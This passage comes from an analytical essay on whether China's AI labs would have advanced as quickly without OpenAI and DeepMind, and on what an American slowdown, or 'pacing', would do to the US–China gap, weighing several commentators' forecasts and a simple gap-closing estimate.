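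Nobody has tested the slipstream claim, because American labs have kept advancing since 2023. A short lag doesn't refute it either, since a follower can stay very close behind the leader. But the essay gives little evidence that China needed OpenAI in particular. Of the three foreign systems it says Chinese labs imitated, two came from Google and DeepMind. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and the essay used China's weakness to argue that the United States could regulate AI without falling behind China.

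The pseudonymous writer Gwern took a harder line, saying that Chinese labs were "mostly just chasing Western taillights" because that was less risky. Gwern (2024), in *The State of Chinese AI*, suggested three tests, which is more than most commentators do:

- After six months, where did the result that everyone was rushing to imitate come from? DeepSeek's R1 had appeared within two months, and researchers around the world copied its training method, though OpenAI had shown a reasoning model first.
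- After 12 months, was the best AI data centre in mainland China? It was not, and the largest American training runs used far more compute than the largest Chinese ones.
- After 18 months, were people using a Chinese model for the hardest tasks because it was clearly better? In May 2026 the strongest models were still American.

Gwern was therefore mostly wrong on the first test and right on two others. He had also expected Chinese labs to stay about six months behind whether or not the chip restrictions remained. They have stayed roughly that far behind, but the restrictions have remained too, so his explanation is still untested. He admitted he did not hold the view very strongly and knew no Mandarin.

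### Would China have got there anyway?

*America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, from the American think tank CEPA, argues that China will reach advanced AI "sooner or later", probably within a few years, whatever the US does to stop it. It cites DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's two degrees from Zhejiang University and the company's reportedly homegrown research team.

This is good evidence of ability but weak evidence about timing, since getting there "sooner or later" could still mean a two-year delay. CEPA's examples, R1 and K3, both came after American companies had released comparable models.

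*Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post that collects failed predictions, has the same problem. One prediction was that China had "neither the resources nor any interest" in competing to build AGI. DeepSeek and Moonshot have refuted that, but a country can have both because others have shown it what to aim for.

The number of Chinese labs is a better argument. The date of an independent Chinese discovery depends on whichever lab succeeds first, so more labs trying should bring it forward. Gul gives the example of the phone maker Xiaomi, which released its first MiMo models in 2025 and within 12 months accounted for nearly a fifth of all use on OpenRouter. But extra labs help less if they all wait for the same American company to go first. China also had far fewer labs in 2020, so this argument applies better to reasoning models and coding agents than to GPT-3.

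Hsu's view falls somewhere in between. Gwern had read him as saying that Chinese science avoids daring leaps and that the government felt no need to race. Hsu replied that Chinese institutions do pursue "very obvious wins" in a coordinated way, and that government and industry plan together to stay at the frontier of AI. But large language models were not an obvious win in 2019, so if Chinese institutions move quickly once a goal is obvious, they would have needed a demonstration first.

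### Could a more open frontier have helped?

Chinese labs might even have gained from the absence of OpenAI and Anthropic if Google and Meta had shared more. Yann LeCun's view that DeepSeek benefited from open research gives this some support, though he was not discussing a world without OpenAI.

GLM-130B matched GPT-3 after 25 months. If Google had reached the same level a year after OpenAI but published its weights, and a Chinese team had adapted them in three months, China would have had such a model after 15 months, ten months sooner than it did. But Chinese developers would have gained less experience training one, and would still have needed that experience to build a better model.

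Google probably would have been less open. It published its methods freely until about 2023 but did not release the weights of LaMDA or PaLM. Increased competition after ChatGPT may have led it to publish less, so without OpenAI it could have kept publishing freely for longer.

Meta released model weights while it was behind. Epoch AI recounts that Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in July 2024. Meta later reportedly discussed abandoning its largest open model in favour of a closed one, and by April 2026 it was promising open versions of its next models only "eventually". A company with the best model has more to lose by giving it away. Meta might also have struggled to lead. Lambert repeats a rumour that internal politics brought down the team behind Llama, a problem that more money would not have fixed.

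A more open frontier would therefore have helped Chinese labs mainly if Google had led and published its research while Meta followed closely with open weights. Chinese labs might then have reached some milestones only a few months later than they did. But that openness would not have replaced ChatGPT's effect on founders and investors.

### If American labs slowed down now

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter about "pacing", meaning deliberately slowing the most advanced AI development. This raised a similar question about the future, namely how large the gap between American and Chinese AI would be if American labs slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that this matters more than the current lag. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown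 part, built on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States.

Only some of the American-derived part comes from OpenAI and Anthropic:

| American-derived component | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | Nvidia |
| Distillation | OpenAI and Anthropic, with some from Google |
| Purchased training environments | American data companies |
| Espionage and returning researchers | American labs and universities generally |
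| Help from American models with research | Largely Anthropic |

The size of each part is unknown. Purchases of training environments may be small, since Chinese labs often build their own. tilmanr and Schaeffer focus on distillation because it plausibly matters a lot and American companies could do something about it.

A rough calculation shows why the division matters. Suppose that American labs stopped improving their models, and that a share u of Chinese progress came from the United States and stopped at the same moment. A gap of G months would close in:

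time to close = G / (1 − u)

One estimate of the gap comes from a commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), who notes that GPT-5.5 Pro passed K3.1 Pro's score on Epoch AI's index six months before K3.1 Pro came out. A six-month gap would take six months to close if u were zero, 12 months if it were a half and 30 months if it were four-fifths. The last two figures are too high, because Chinese labs could keep learning from existing American models for a while.

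The division matters most for pauses of roughly six months to three years, and little for very short or very long ones. Abu Baker argues that American labs could pause for a month without losing their lead, and this holds whatever the value of u. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants many years of slowdown and accepts that the American lead is far too short for that without a deal with China.

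Advocates of pacing expect it to slow China as well. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might let the American lab do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good, so it could slow down and still match Chinese progress. Both arguments are reasonable, but they come from people who want a slowdown and so have an interest in making it look safe.

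### Why a slowdown is a different test

A slowdown today would be weak evidence about a world without OpenAI, because it would cut off only future examples for Chinese labs to follow, while OpenAI's absence would have removed earlier ones too. tilmanr and Schaeffer's list of American-derived capabilities omits demonstrations and published methods, which makes sense for a forecast because they can't be taken back. Chinese labs already know that large models, chatbots, reasoning and coding agents work, and they have the papers, billions of dollars and staff with years of experience.

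Chinese labs could therefore keep advancing at a good pace during a pause, even if they had once depended heavily on OpenAI. The announcement of a pause might even encourage them, by suggesting that American labs had seen something powerful. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern similarly argues that the first country to build AGI would set off a race, because others would then know that it was possible and understand much of how to build it.

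AI also does more of the research than it did in 2020. According to Qi, the independent evaluator METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mainly because the company uses them in its own research. A pause would remove some of that advantage, which barely existed when GPT-3 came out.

### Removing DeepMind as well

If DeepMind counts as a safety-motivated lab, the counterfactual must exclude it too. This barely changes the estimate for GPT-3, because Google's other researchers built GShard, the Switch Transformer and PaLM. Chinese labs would not have had Chinchilla, DeepMind's correction to OpenAI's scaling law. But without OpenAI that law would not have existed, and Baidu's version already called for plenty of data.

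Google's other researchers also built LaMDA, so a public chatbot would still have been possible. Training from human feedback would have been set back more, since OpenAI and DeepMind developed its modern form together. Google could have trained its models to imitate good examples instead, as 01.AI largely did, and might have taken a few months longer to produce a useful assistant.

Google would have been considerably weaker in reasoning models and coding agents, because it built Gemini after merging DeepMind with its own AI team in 2023. American progress in these areas could plausibly have been delayed by two or three years. That delay would have made little difference to China if its labs could have made the same advances by themselves within 12 to 18 months, since their pace would then have depended on their own discoveries.

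But that limit also depends partly on the missing labs. GRPO is DeepSeek's simpler version of an OpenAI algorithm, and DeepSeek's researchers grew up in a field that OpenAI and DeepMind had helped make exciting. Without that algorithm and that excitement, Chinese labs might have taken six months to a year longer to reach the two later milestones on their own, though they could still have built on Google's Transformer.
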